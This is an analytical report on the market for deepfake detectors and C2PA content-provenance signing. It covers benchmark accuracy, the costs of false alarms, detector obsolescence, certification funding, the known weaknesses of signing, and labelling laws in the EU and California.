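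This doesn't mean the threat is invented. Vendors see attacks that nobody else sees, and their figures may be the only ones available. But they have an incentive to publish the figures that sound worst, so a buyer should at least ask how many genuine calls or applicants are behind each one.

### A business or a feature?

In the spring 2026 interview, Balasubramaniyan named three rivals, Reality Defender, GetReal and Clarity, and said they dealt only with deepfakes while Pindrop solved "the entire identity problem". In May GetReal added continuous identity checks to its product. In August Deel, which sells payroll and hiring software, bought Clarity.

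Deel bought Clarity, a deepfake-detection startup whose software it already used, for a reported $45 million to $50 million in cash and shares, about 3% of Deel's annual revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Deel acquires deepfake-detection startup Clarity as fake hire problem grows*). Deel will run the checks from the first interview through to an employee's access to company computers. Deel customers that might otherwise have bought a separate detector to catch fake applicants will now probably use the one in Deel's software.

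Other firms are putting detection inside products that people already use. Customers have been able to run Pindrop's detector in Zoom meetings since November 2025. Reality Defender agreed to build its detection into the identity platform 1Kosmos, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud threat continues to spur deepfake detection integration, investment, development*. In June 2026 the antivirus maker Bitdefender (2026) launched RealCheck, which estimates whether a video is manipulated and whether it is part of a scam. RealCheck is a separate product for now, but the company could easily add it to an antivirus subscription.

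Phones could reach the people this market leaves out. When a fraudster rings a grandfather, his bank has no access to the call, but his phone does, and it can analyse the voice without sending the recording anywhere. In 2025 Honor, a Chinese manufacturer, added a detector of face-swapped video calls to its phones. But phone makers don't bear their customers' fraud losses, so they would add detection to sell phones and have little reason to keep improving it once it had served that purpose.

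Bundling would also push prices down. Singal (2026), in *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*, reports a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion voice checks a year by 2028. At 21 cents each, Reality Defender's lowest public price, those checks would bring in about $1.2 billion. At one cent, which seems more likely for a feature that runs on every call, they would bring in about $55 million, perhaps half of what Pindrop earns now.

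Most companies will probably end up buying detection as part of another product. A few specialists could survive by supplying the models inside those products, as Reality Defender already does, and by selling to customers who need to examine a single disputed file carefully. RealScan's listing includes reports for legal case files and versions that run on government computers with no internet connection. Such customers will pay for a detector whose errors they can measure, while someone who gets detection free with a payroll system or a phone is less likely to ask how often it is wrong.

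## VendorBench-100: what buyers of detection get

*VendorBench-100* is a rare side-by-side test of detectors that buyers can choose from. Six researchers at universities in Portugal and India released the current version in July 2026. They gave the same 100 pictures, 79 fakes and 21 real photos, to 36 systems. These were five commercial services, seven general AI models that can interpret pictures, and 24 open-source detectors.

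The researchers deliberately chose difficult pictures. The fakes included selfies with only the face swapped, stills from AI video generators such as Sora and Veo, and real photos that a phone's AI tools had altered in one small area. Seventy-eight of the 100 pictures were at most 256 pixels on their longer side, so they had lost much of the fine detail that many detectors rely on. The researchers named the files with numbers because some systems could have read the answer from a descriptive filename.

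### The detector that always answers "fake"

A program that called every picture fake would score 79% on this test without looking at anything. Only three of the 36 systems had a higher accuracy. The researchers therefore ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right):

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

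TP is the number of fakes caught, FN the fakes missed, TN the real photos cleared and FP the real photos wrongly flagged. Reality Defender caught 66 fakes, missed 13, cleared 19 real photos and wrongly flagged two. The top of the fraction is 66 × 19 − 2 × 13 = 1,228 and the bottom is about 1,900, which gives 0.646. For the program that always answers "fake", TN and FN are both zero, so the top and bottom of the fraction are also zero. By convention, this counts as a score of 0.

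| System | Type | Fakes caught | Real photos flagged | Accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 96% | 0.876 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 85% | 0.646 |
| Gemini | General model | 41 of 79 | 1 of 21 | 61% | 0.389 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 49% | 0.322 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 49% | 0.322 |
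| Hive | Commercial | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 45% | 0.290 |
| NTIRE 2026 | Open-source | 43 of 79 | 4 of 21 | 60% | 0.289 |
| dima806 | Open-source | 79 of 79 | 19 of 21 | 81% | 0.277 |
| Always "fake" | None | 79 of 79 | 21 of 21 | 79% | 0 |

Neural Defend gave no verdict on one fake. The commercial services did best on average, with a median coefficient of 0.322, compared with 0.199 for the general models and 0.062 for the open-source detectors. However, three of the five commercial services did worse than Gemini or no better than Claude. The open-source detector dima806 had the third-highest accuracy of all 36 systems because it called nearly everything fake.

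TruthScan, Hive and the fifth commercial service, Sightengine, flagged no real photos but missed between 65% and 75% of the fakes. Their underlying scores were better than these results suggest. TruthScan's AUC, the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real photo, was 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. But it called a picture fake only when the score passed 50 out of 100, and most fakes scored lower. The researchers regard this as poor calibration, though it may also be a sensible default for customers who see few fakes and many real photos, for whom false alarms are the main problem.

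### Twenty-one real photos

The test measures false alarms badly because it has only 21 real photos. Neural Defend flagged three of them, or 14%, but its true false-positive rate on similar pictures could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 36%. TruthScan flagged none, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. A buyer can't tell from these results which of the two raises fewer false alarms.

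*VendorBench-100* acknowledges that its results come from a single run of each system and have no margins of error. Some of the general models' answers were collected through a web browser instead of a controlled connection. The paper's first version presented a divergence between the coefficient and AUC as its central finding, but the July version reports that the two mostly agree. Outsiders have to request access to the pictures to check them.

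Neural Defend won by a wide margin, so a link between the company and the researchers would matter. The paper has no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Nothing public seems to connect its six authors to Neural Defend, and none of them is among the executives the company names in its publicity. Chance is a more likely source of error, although the gap between 0.876 and 0.646 would probably remain in a somewhat larger test.

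### Neural Defend's 99.93%

Neural Defend advertises a more impressive number for voices. *Neural Defend ranked #1 in the world for audio deepfake detection* (2026), a press release that Business Standard carried as sponsored content, reports that two of the company's models each scored 99.93%, with three errors in 4,524 clips. The scores come from a public ranking of 28 systems by Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI.

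Podonos is a better source on detector accuracy than a vendor's own laboratory because it gives every system the same clips, half real and half from modern voice-cloning services, and keeps the answers secret. Vendors usually claim about 99% accuracy, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, but each one chooses its own test recordings.

The clips are public, however. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* invites vendors to run their detectors on the clips and email in the predictions, and Neural Defend's technology chief says the company did this. A vendor could in principle try several models and send the most plausible answers, though nobody has suggested that Neural Defend cheated. The test is only in English. Podonos may also have a conflict of interest, since Resemble AI, an early leader in the ranking, used Podonos to evaluate one of its voice generators.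 Resemble AI has since lost first place, so there is no sign of favouritism.

The number of systems scoring above 95% rose from two in the first release in May 2026, which Biometric Update covered in *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark*, to 13 by November. This doesn't show that the typical detector on sale has improved, because Podonos mostly added new systems to an unchanged set of clips, and companies are more likely to enter when they expect to do well.

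A detector's score on pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on voices. Reality Defender came second on the picture test, but Podonos found that it flagged 53.7% of real audio clips as fake and was 71% accurate overall. The accuracy figure covers only the 3,745 clips long enough for Reality Defender's software to accept. A company that chose Reality Defender for its picture results and then used it on phone calls could therefore find it much less reliable.

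### Fakes that people actually meet

Detectors tend to do worse on fakes "in the wild", which people have shared or used for fraud, than on laboratory collections. The best-known test of this kind, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, used material from social media. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), open-source detectors lost 45% to 50% of their AUC compared with academic tests, and no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. The best commercial detector got 82% on pictures and 78% on video.

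Buyers can't find out which product that was because contracts with the vendors kept the commercial results anonymous. The test covered firms including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop.

Purdue University ran another real-world test, which The Hacker News (2025) promotes on behalf of Incode, the seller of a detector called Deepsight. On video, Deepsight had the best accuracy of the commercial tools, 77.27%, and a false-acceptance rate of 10.53%. If that rate is the share of fakes that passed as real, as is usual, Deepsight must have flagged more than 22.73% of the genuine videos as fake, because its overall error rate was 22.73% and its error rate on fakes was lower. The article doesn't give the error rate on genuine videos, which an honest customer would care about most.

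Free detectors are not a reliable alternative. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open-source methods on 2.6 million images in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. The best averaged 75.0% accuracy and the worst 37.5%. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%, and that ordinary image compression made them perform worse.

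Voice detectors have the same problem. *VoiceWukong* (2025) tested 12 of them and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real voices. The best detector had a rate of 13.5%, and all the others were above 20%. Part of the reason may be that calls pass through so much software. Phone networks, for example, compress every call. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) found that a detector mistook harmless traces of audio compression and speech enhancement for signs of a fake.

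### A million calls

Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 100 use a fake voice, and its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. The detector catches 95 fakes but also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 genuine calls, so only about one flagged call in 527 is fake.

A reviewer has to check each flagged call. Listening to it again is unlikely to help much if the software had trouble classifying it, so the reviewer would probably ring the customer back on a known number. At $5 a review, an invented figure, the bank would spend about $250,000, or $2,640 for each fake it catches.

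The table applies the same calculation to error rates that Podonos published, together with those in Neural Defend's press release.

| Detector | Accuracy in the test | Fakes caught | False alarms | Review cost per fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99.93% | 100 | 1,000 | $55 |
| Resemble AI | 98.05% | 99 | 24,998 | $1,270 |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 96 | 61,994 | $3,220 |
| Corsound AI | 87.79% | 77 | 9,999 | $655 |
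| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 96 | 536,946 | $27,900 |

Corsound AI's detector is much less accurate than Pindrop's, but each fake it catches costs the bank a fifth as much because it wrongly flags 1.0% of genuine clips, compared with Pindrop's 6.2%. Half the clips in the test are fake, so accuracy gives equal weight to missed fakes and false alarms. When one call in 10,000 is fake, false alarms account for almost all the cost. At that rate, even Neural Defend's detector would raise ten false alarms for every fake if it performed as well on real calls as in the test.

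The bank also pays for the scans. A detector is worth buying when

f·h·L > s + r·[f·h + a·(1 − f)]

where f is the share of calls that are fake, h is the share of fakes the detector catches, a is its false-positive rate, L is the average loss prevented by catching a fake, s is the price of a scan and r is the cost of a review. The left side is the average saving per call. The right side is the price of the scan plus the average cost of reviews.

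Reality Defender's standard plan charges 30 cents a scan. At that price, the detector in the first example pays for itself only if each fake it catches prevents a loss of at least about $5,800. For the scam calls in the first section, which caused an average loss of $400 each, it would pay for itself only if at least one call in 680 were fake.

The bank can spend much less per fake caught by scanning fewer calls. Suppose 80 of the 100 fakes are among the 20,000 calls in which someone asks to change a phone number or make a large payment. If the bank scans only those calls, it catches 76 fakes and raises 996 false alarms. Scans and reviews together cost about $11,400, or $150 per fake caught. The bank misses 19 of the 95 fakes it would otherwise have caught, but cuts its costs by 98%.

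Job interviews are an easier case if the share of fake applicants is close to the one in six that Pindrop's chief executive reported. Among 1,000 applicants, the same detector would catch 158 fakes and raise 42 false alarms, so about four flags in five would be right. The 42 honest applicants could still miss out on a job because of the mistakes. An employer that rejects them without a second check saves the cost of the review and may never learn of the error.

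### Why detectors go out of date

A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, such as regular patterns in the fine detail of a picture. Because these traces differ between generators, a detector trained on some generators often fails on others. The *MNW benchmark* (2025) found that this was still a significant challenge for most detectors.

*SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro et al., 2026) measured the effect on video by testing 15 detectors on 20,445 videos of people made with recent open-source generators. Detectors that examine faces scored 13 to 55 points lower in AUC on these videos than on an older collection of face-swaps, with an average drop of 27 points. Heavy compression lowered their AUC by another 23 points. Retraining on the new videos closed the gap but made the detectors worse on older fakes. Defenders therefore have to keep retraining their detectors without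 losing accuracy on older fakes, to keep up with attackers who only have to download the latest generator.

A detector's best possible accuracy falls gradually as generators improve, until it reaches the limit that Aczel and colleagues proved, where fakes match real pictures exactly. At any stage, the best a detector can do is label each picture real or fake, whichever is more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all pictures are fake, and that a certain flaw appears in 21% of fakes and 1% of real photos. If the flaw is the only difference between them, the best rule is to flag pictures that have it, which is right 60% of the time. If a better generator leaves the flaw in only 5% of its pictures, the best possible accuracy falls to 52%. At 1%, it is 50%.

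Real generators are still some way from that limit. Aczel and colleagues studied when detection is easier by training the same generator separately on 19 collections of pictures, then training detectors on the results. Detection was easiest for collections of medium variety. The generator copied very simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, almost perfectly, while in very varied collections its mistakes looked like ordinary variation. Larger detectors handled variety better. Detection also became easier as resolution rose from 32 to 128 pixels a side, because the generator made more visible errors in fine detail.

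One of the paper's detectors, a larger network already trained on ordinary photos, was nearly perfect on most collections, so "unwinnable" in the title describes the eventual outcome, not the present. But these detectors had trained on thousands of examples from the same generator they faced, and a bank rarely knows which generator a fraudster used. The pictures were also tiny, so the findings may not apply to modern photos. If they do, an attacker gains from sending a small, compressed picture or making an ordinary phone call, both of which cost nothing extra.

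### Paying people to fool the detector

Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, a detection company that tries to keep up with new generators by paying outsiders to attack its detectors. Its market runs on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Validators send prompts to people who run generators, then check that the pictures and videos they get back match the prompts and carry suitable provenance records. The people who made them later earn more for those that fool the detectors currently in the market, which gives them a financial reason to adopt new generators quickly.

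Other participants submit detectors. BitMind's software scores them on public collections, a private test set and fresh fakes from the market, and the best detector for each medium takes the whole prize for that round. BitMind then adapts the winning designs for its own product.

The score combines two measures, each rescaled so that higher is better. M is based on the Matthews coefficient, and B rewards a detector whose stated confidence is close to the truth:

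score = (M^1.2 × B^1.8)^(1/3)

A detector that scores 0.8 on both M and B gets 0.8 overall, while one that scores 0.9 on M and 0.5 on B gets only 0.63. A participant therefore can't win with a detector that sorts pictures well but gives badly misleading confidence scores. This is useful to a buyer who has to decide how high a confidence score should trigger a review.

Miyachi and Uys report that the market keeps BitMind's detector more current. On a fixed set of pictures from recent generators, AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version. For video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The later versions had trained on other output from the same generators, so the test measures how quickly BitMind catches up with a generator after it appears. In a stricter test, the April version caught 92.3% of pictures and 80.0% of videos that participants made more than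 two months later.

That second test had no genuine pictures or videos, so it couldn't measure false alarms. BitMind's detector looked worse on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. With its threshold set to flag 1% of genuine media, it caught 58% of the fake pictures and 24% of the fake videos. At those rates, if 100 of a million video meetings were fake, it would catch 24 and raise 9,999 false alarms. Miyachi and Uys deserve credit for publishing these numbers, which vendors usually leave out.

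The market rewards participants for supplying difficult fakes, but not genuine recordings that seem suspicious, such as a call over a bad line from someone with a heavy cold. A bank where few calls are fake needs those genuine recordings more than it needs difficult fakes. The fakes may also differ from those fraudsters use, because participants earn money by fooling software, while a fraudster has to fool a person and may manage that with an old generator and a convincing story.

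BitMind also publishes the fakes, including 50,399 pictures from 78 participants. Rival firms can train on them, but attackers can also study them to see which generators work best. That risk seems smaller because attackers can already test their fakes against detectors that offer free scans.

### What a buyer can test

Large buyers can learn a lot about a detector without these rankings. A bank already has recordings of genuine calls, so it can measure the false-positive rate itself. Scanning 10,000 past calls at 30 cents each costs $3,000, and if the true rate is 1%, the result will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of it. One or two undiscovered fakes would make almost no difference. The bank would learn more from this than from any public test about how the detector handles the bank's own customers, accents and phone lines.

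The share of fakes a detector misses is harder to measure. The bank can clone the voices of staff who agree to it, using several current tools, but the result covers only those tools and goes out of date as new ones appear, so the bank would have to repeat the test every few months. Even so, it can learn the error rate that accounts for most of its costs, so the detection market is less of a lemons market for large buyers than it first appeared.

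Smaller buyers are more like Akerlof's car buyers. A local newspaper that checks five pictures a month will never see enough errors to judge a detector, and neither will a family worried about one phone call. They depend on public tests, where a vendor may be anonymous or may have done well on a different medium from the one they need.

A guarantee would help both groups. Suppose a vendor promised a false-positive rate of at most 1% and agreed to pay $5 for each false alarm above that. If the true rate were 5%, a million genuine calls would cost the vendor about $200,000, so only a vendor that believed its own figure would sign. Reality Defender's published plans instead charge by the scan, whether or not the verdict is correct.

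## C2PA certification: who pays to prove that a picture is real

Detection firms have to keep up with every new generator. Provenance systems avoid this by relying on honest people to sign their own pictures. The coalition behind Content Credentials has 11 steering members, including Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC, according to C2PA's *Membership* page. The standard has no licence fee, but signing still costs money, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the signer.

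### From the camera to the viewer

When a camera that supports Content Credentials takes a picture, it writes a record that C2PA (2025) describes as having three parts. The assertions are statements about the picture, for example that a camera created it or that someone edited it with AI. The claim ties the assertions together, and a digital signature seals the whole record. One assertion must contain a hash, a short code that the camera computes from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a record copied onto another picture won't match it.

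The camera signs a picture with a private key, a secret number that it stores. A certificate authority, such as DigiCert or SSL.com, issues a certificate to vouch for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Secure websites work in much the same way. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026), written for DigiCert, explains that the certificate names the product that signed, not the photographer. A newspaper can add its own name to the record by signing again with an identity certificate. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified.

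If the photographer then edits the picture in Photoshop, the software adds a new record that refers back to the camera's. Each further edit adds another record, as long as every program used supports the standard.

Certificates expire, so a signature also needs a trusted timestamp. The signing software sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which returns it with a signed date. Years later, anyone checking the signature can confirm that it was made while the certificate was valid.

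A viewer can upload the picture to a free checking website. The software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives three possible results.

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Nobody has altered the record, or the part of the file it protects, since the signing | Whether the signer is someone C2PA recognises |
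| Trusted | The same, and the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list | Whether the statements in the record are true |
| No Content Credentials found | Nothing about whether the picture is real | Whether nobody signed it or somebody removed the record |

### What a signature leaves out

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) emphasises that a valid signature links the record to a particular key but does not certify that its statements are true. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a deepfake on a screen, the camera correctly records that it took a photograph. A newspaper can also sign a genuine picture with a false caption.

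Even the file may have unprotected parts, because the standard lets software exclude some data from the hash so that people can later remove private details, such as a photo's location. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced timestamps without the checking tools detecting it. The group describes its study as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA and advises against relying on the system for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Krawetz has developed a rival signing scheme, so he isn't a neutral critic, but other researchers can repeat the demonstrations.

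In 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, although C2PA's *FAQs* state that faking Content Credentials would require breaking today's cryptography. Nikon had launched its signing service for the camera on 27 August. It confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. It later told users that it would revoke the certificates it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

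Revoking a certificate helps only if checking tools look for revocations, which is why PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) described the problem as partly outside Nikon's control. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 and found that, months later, Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature on the AI image. Another approved tool rejected it, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes the revocation check optional for privacy reasons. Nikon lost its service and some of its reputation because of the fault, but the maker of a checking tool loses little if the tool gives a viewer the wrong answer.

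### Who tests the products

C2PA opened its conformance programme on 4 June 2025 to approve signing products, checking tools and certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit diagrams and documents. Makers of signing products also have to explain how they create and store keys and prevent misuse, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded to promote the standard.

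The programme has two assurance levels. Level 1 is more flexible, while Level 2 requires hardware that protects the keys and also requires evidence that the device is in a secure state when it requests a certificate. The certificate authority writes the level into the certificate, so checking software can read it. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2.

At launch, C2PA certification relied on applicants' own word. Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design the programme, said at a meeting that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). He expected independent checks and fees to come later. In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues reported that certification still rested largely on self-reporting, with no examination of how products functioned or of their source code. C2PA's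 staff read the documents and ask questions, so an applicant can't just declare itself compliant. But someone reading a diagram could easily miss a fault like Nikon's, which Horshack found by using the camera.

C2PA's budget may explain the light testing. The Joint Development Foundation, which provides the coalition's legal structure, publishes a membership agreement that sets annual fees of $27,000 for steering members, $5,000 for general members and nothing for contributors. With 11 steering and 37 general members, C2PA would collect at most $482,000 a year, or about $439,000 after the Linux Foundation's 9% administration charge. If an outside security audit cost $50,000, which is a guess, that would pay for eight a year. C2PA had approved 54 products from 31 companies by May 2026, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. An unofficial copy of a later agreement, the Joint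 Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), lists a steering fee of $35,000, and the increase would pay for about two more audits a year.

Approval became more important on 1 January 2026, when C2PA froze the interim trust list that early products had relied on. Nobody can join that list now, and its certificates will stop working for signing as they expire. Pictures signed while those certificates were valid still pass against the old list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, but checking tools don't have to use it and must label the results differently if they do. A company that wants the "trusted" result for new pictures now has to pass the programme and get its certificate from an approved authority. DigiCert became one of the first approved authorities in 2025, and SSL.com was approved the same year.

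### What signing costs

| Item | Who pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Using the standard | Nobody | Free |
| C2PA membership, which is optional | Companies that want a say in the standard | $0 to $27,000 a year, plus Linux Foundation membership at the paid levels |
| Passing the conformance programme | Maker of the product | Staff time; no published fee |
| Signing certificate | Maker of the product | Free for Level 1 at SSL.com; otherwise each authority sets its price |
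| Identity certificate | Publisher | Hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year |
| Changing software and routines | Publisher or maker | Usually most of the total |

The last two rows come from IPTC (2026), which advises newsrooms on adopting the standard. A newsroom has to sign every size of each picture its website generates and stop its software from deleting the records. Shanley adds renewing certificates, protecting keys and keeping up with changes to the standard. DigiCert sells a service that does this work, so Shanley has reason to stress how hard it is, but IPTC, which doesn't sell such a service, also calls integration the main cost.

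These costs are largely fixed, so small publishers pay more per picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a local newspaper pays $1,000 a year for an identity certificate and $10,000 for a developer's work that lasts five years. That is $3,000 a year, or $1.50 for each of the 2,000 pictures it publishes annually. A national publisher that spends 20 times as much on 500,000 pictures a year pays 12 cents each.

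A small newspaper can avoid some of the work by using software that already signs content. But IPTC knew of only one approved commercial service, Trufo, with built-in support for the method IPTC recommends, in which the publisher's name appears alongside the software's. With the other services, the newspaper has to add its name itself.

### Why SSL.com gives certificates away

SSL.com began giving away Level 1 certificates in May or June 2026; its product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, gives both months. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, the company's chief executive, Leo Grove, writes that enterprise prices would exclude the small teams doing much of the innovative work, and that good standards stall when the first step costs too much.

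SSL.com also gives up little revenue by offering free certificates. Only an approved product can use a signing certificate, so even if SSL.com had won all 54 products approved by May and charged $1,000 for each, it would have earned $54,000. A free certificate lasts a year, by which time a successful customer may need something SSL.com charges for. The premium tier includes technical support, automation, warranties and the right to resell identity certificates. The free tier also excludes Level 2 certificates and certificates for phones and cameras.

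Free timestamps are also limited. The product page lists 2,500 a year, while Grove's article lists 10,000. A site that signs 100 pictures a day would use up the smaller allowance in 25 days and the larger one in 100. If it signed five sizes of each picture, as IPTC's advice might require, the allowances would last five and 20 days.

DigiCert has a similar plan but already runs the whole signing process for its customers, who pay to send it files and get them back signed. Both companies seem to expect little income from the certificates themselves. Website certificates also became a minor source of income after Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began issuing them free in 2015.

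### What an unsigned picture tells a viewer

The signer pays, but the viewer gets most of the benefit, and the benefit depends on how many other people sign. Suppose that 1,000 pictures are circulating, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fake, and that no fake carries a camera's record. If f is the share of pictures that are fake and s is the share of genuine pictures with a record, the chance that a picture without one is fake is

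f / [f + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

| Genuine pictures with a record | Genuine pictures without one | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

If only 5% of honest photographers sign, a missing record barely raises the chance that a picture is fake above 10%, the share of fakes among all pictures. A missing record becomes strong evidence only when nearly every honest photographer signs. Each new signer makes a missing record a little more informative, which helps viewers and everyone else who signs, but the new signer pays the whole cost. A newspaper therefore has good reason to wait until others have signed.

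Website owners once had a similar reason to delay encrypting their sites, but browsers gave them a reason to act by warning visitors. After Google's Chrome began marking all unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018, owners risked losing customers. Grove hopes that picture signing will become as routine as website encryption, but no comparable company warns people about unsigned pictures.

Such warnings would also hurt honest people. At 90% adoption, nearly half of the unsigned pictures in the example are genuine, and their owners may just have old phones. C2PA already advises people to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously", and IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to signal that a picture might not be trustworthy. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, point out that some creators don't want to be identifiable. C2PA's basic record doesn't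 name the photographer, which reduces that problem, but someone who avoids signing would still attract suspicion.

### Certifiers paid by those they certify

Companies that want C2PA's approval help fund and govern the body that approves them. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) explains why a certifier paid by sellers might reveal very little.

Suppose again that used cars' values are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and that one certifier chooses both its fee and what it reveals. If it reveals each car's exact value, only owners of cars worth more than the fee will pay. Its best fee is $1,000, which half the owners pay, so it earns an average of $500 a car. If it instead certifies every car and reveals nothing about quality, buyers pay the average value, $1,000, for a certified car and assume that a car without a certificate is worthless. Even the owner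 of the worst car will then pay a fee of almost $1,000, so the certifier earns almost twice as much. If some cars are dangerous enough to have negative value, the certifier rejects those and reveals only that the rest passed. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because owners of good cars gain from a stricter test.

C2PA fits part of this theory. It is the only gatekeeper to its trust list, and it publishes little more than a pass and one of two levels. But Lizzeri's certifier charges as much as it can, while C2PA has published no fee and SSL.com gives certificates away. The likely reason is that Lizzeri's buyers assume the worst about anything uncertified, but viewers of pictures don't. While so few honest pictures carry a record, neither C2PA nor a certificate authority can charge much for the right to make one. C2PA's larger members also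 gain more from wide adoption than they could from fees. So lack of money explains the light testing better than a wish to hide quality does.

Competition between certificate authorities won't improve the testing much, because every authority has to apply C2PA's policy. They can compete on price and service, but a stricter authority couldn't give its customers a better result than "trusted" at the same level. A rival laboratory that bought products and tried to fool them, as Horshack did, would tell buyers more. But if sellers paid for its tests, many would choose a more lenient laboratory unless viewers knew the difference.

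### Platforms that remove the record

Even someone who signs pictures carefully depends on websites that don't share the cost. LinkedIn displays a "cr" symbol on pictures with valid credentials, but IPTC found that it strips the credentials from the copy it displays, so a reader who downloads that copy can't check the picture independently. TikTok reads the credentials when users upload files and automatically labels content made with AI.

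Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often platforms strip records, but two tests in 2025 measured how often platforms told viewers what the records contained. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that it wasn't real. Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms and found that about 30% received a label. A missing label doesn't prove that the platform deleted the record, since it may have kept the record without showing viewers what it contained.

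Platforms often delete hidden data, including C2PA records, when they shrink pictures, partly to protect privacy. IPTC notes that most of the software websites use to deliver images has a setting that preserves the records, so keeping them costs little. But few users look for the records because they seldom see any, which gives platforms little reason to keep them.

Watermarks partly help when a picture loses its C2PA record, because a checker can use the hidden code to find a copy in a database. Google puts its SynthID watermark into Gemini's pictures alongside C2PA records, and OpenAI has announced that it will do the same. Watermarks can survive screenshots, but people can sometimes remove or forge them. Their designs mostly have to stay secret because attackers could reverse-engineer a published one, and somebody has to pay for the database, so recovering a record often means buying from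 another company.

### People who call real evidence fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit guilty people get when they dismiss real evidence as fake. Such denials become more believable as deepfakes become better known. Proof that a recording is genuine might therefore be worth paying for even if nobody has faked a recording of the event.

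In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they showed participants stories about real politicians' scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed opponents for spreading lies. Both kinds raised support for the politician, even among supporters of the other party, and did so more than an apology or silence. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video.

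Experiments on denials give weak support for buying certificates. Denials worked best against written stories, where a signature shows only that a newspaper published the story. They mostly failed against video, where a camera's record would help most, even though the videos had no such record. But the experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, and viewers who have since seen many fake videos may be more willing to doubt a real one. If so, the newspaper or campaigner who publishes the real video would benefit most from a signature.

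Someone who films a powerful official may be unable to use a C2PA certificate safely. Usually, the source proves their identity privately to a newspaper, which then signs the footage publicly. IPTC advises publishers to strip all earlier records from such material and add their own, because tools for removing individual details don't yet work everywhere. The source is safer, but the public can no longer see the camera's record and has to take the newspaper's word, much as it did before C2PA existed.

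### Laws that require labels

Laws are a more dependable source of demand, though mostly for labels on AI output. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in machine-readable form, and people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose them. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require C2PA, as Shanley acknowledges, but according to IPTC, the EU's code of practice recommends combining signed records with watermarks.

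California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after legislators postponed it from January. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden label in the output and offer a free tool for finding it, or face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the origin data they find in files and may not knowingly strip it. This rule would address the deletion of records that IPTC observed on LinkedIn, and would make platforms bear part of the cost of a system that now depends on signers.

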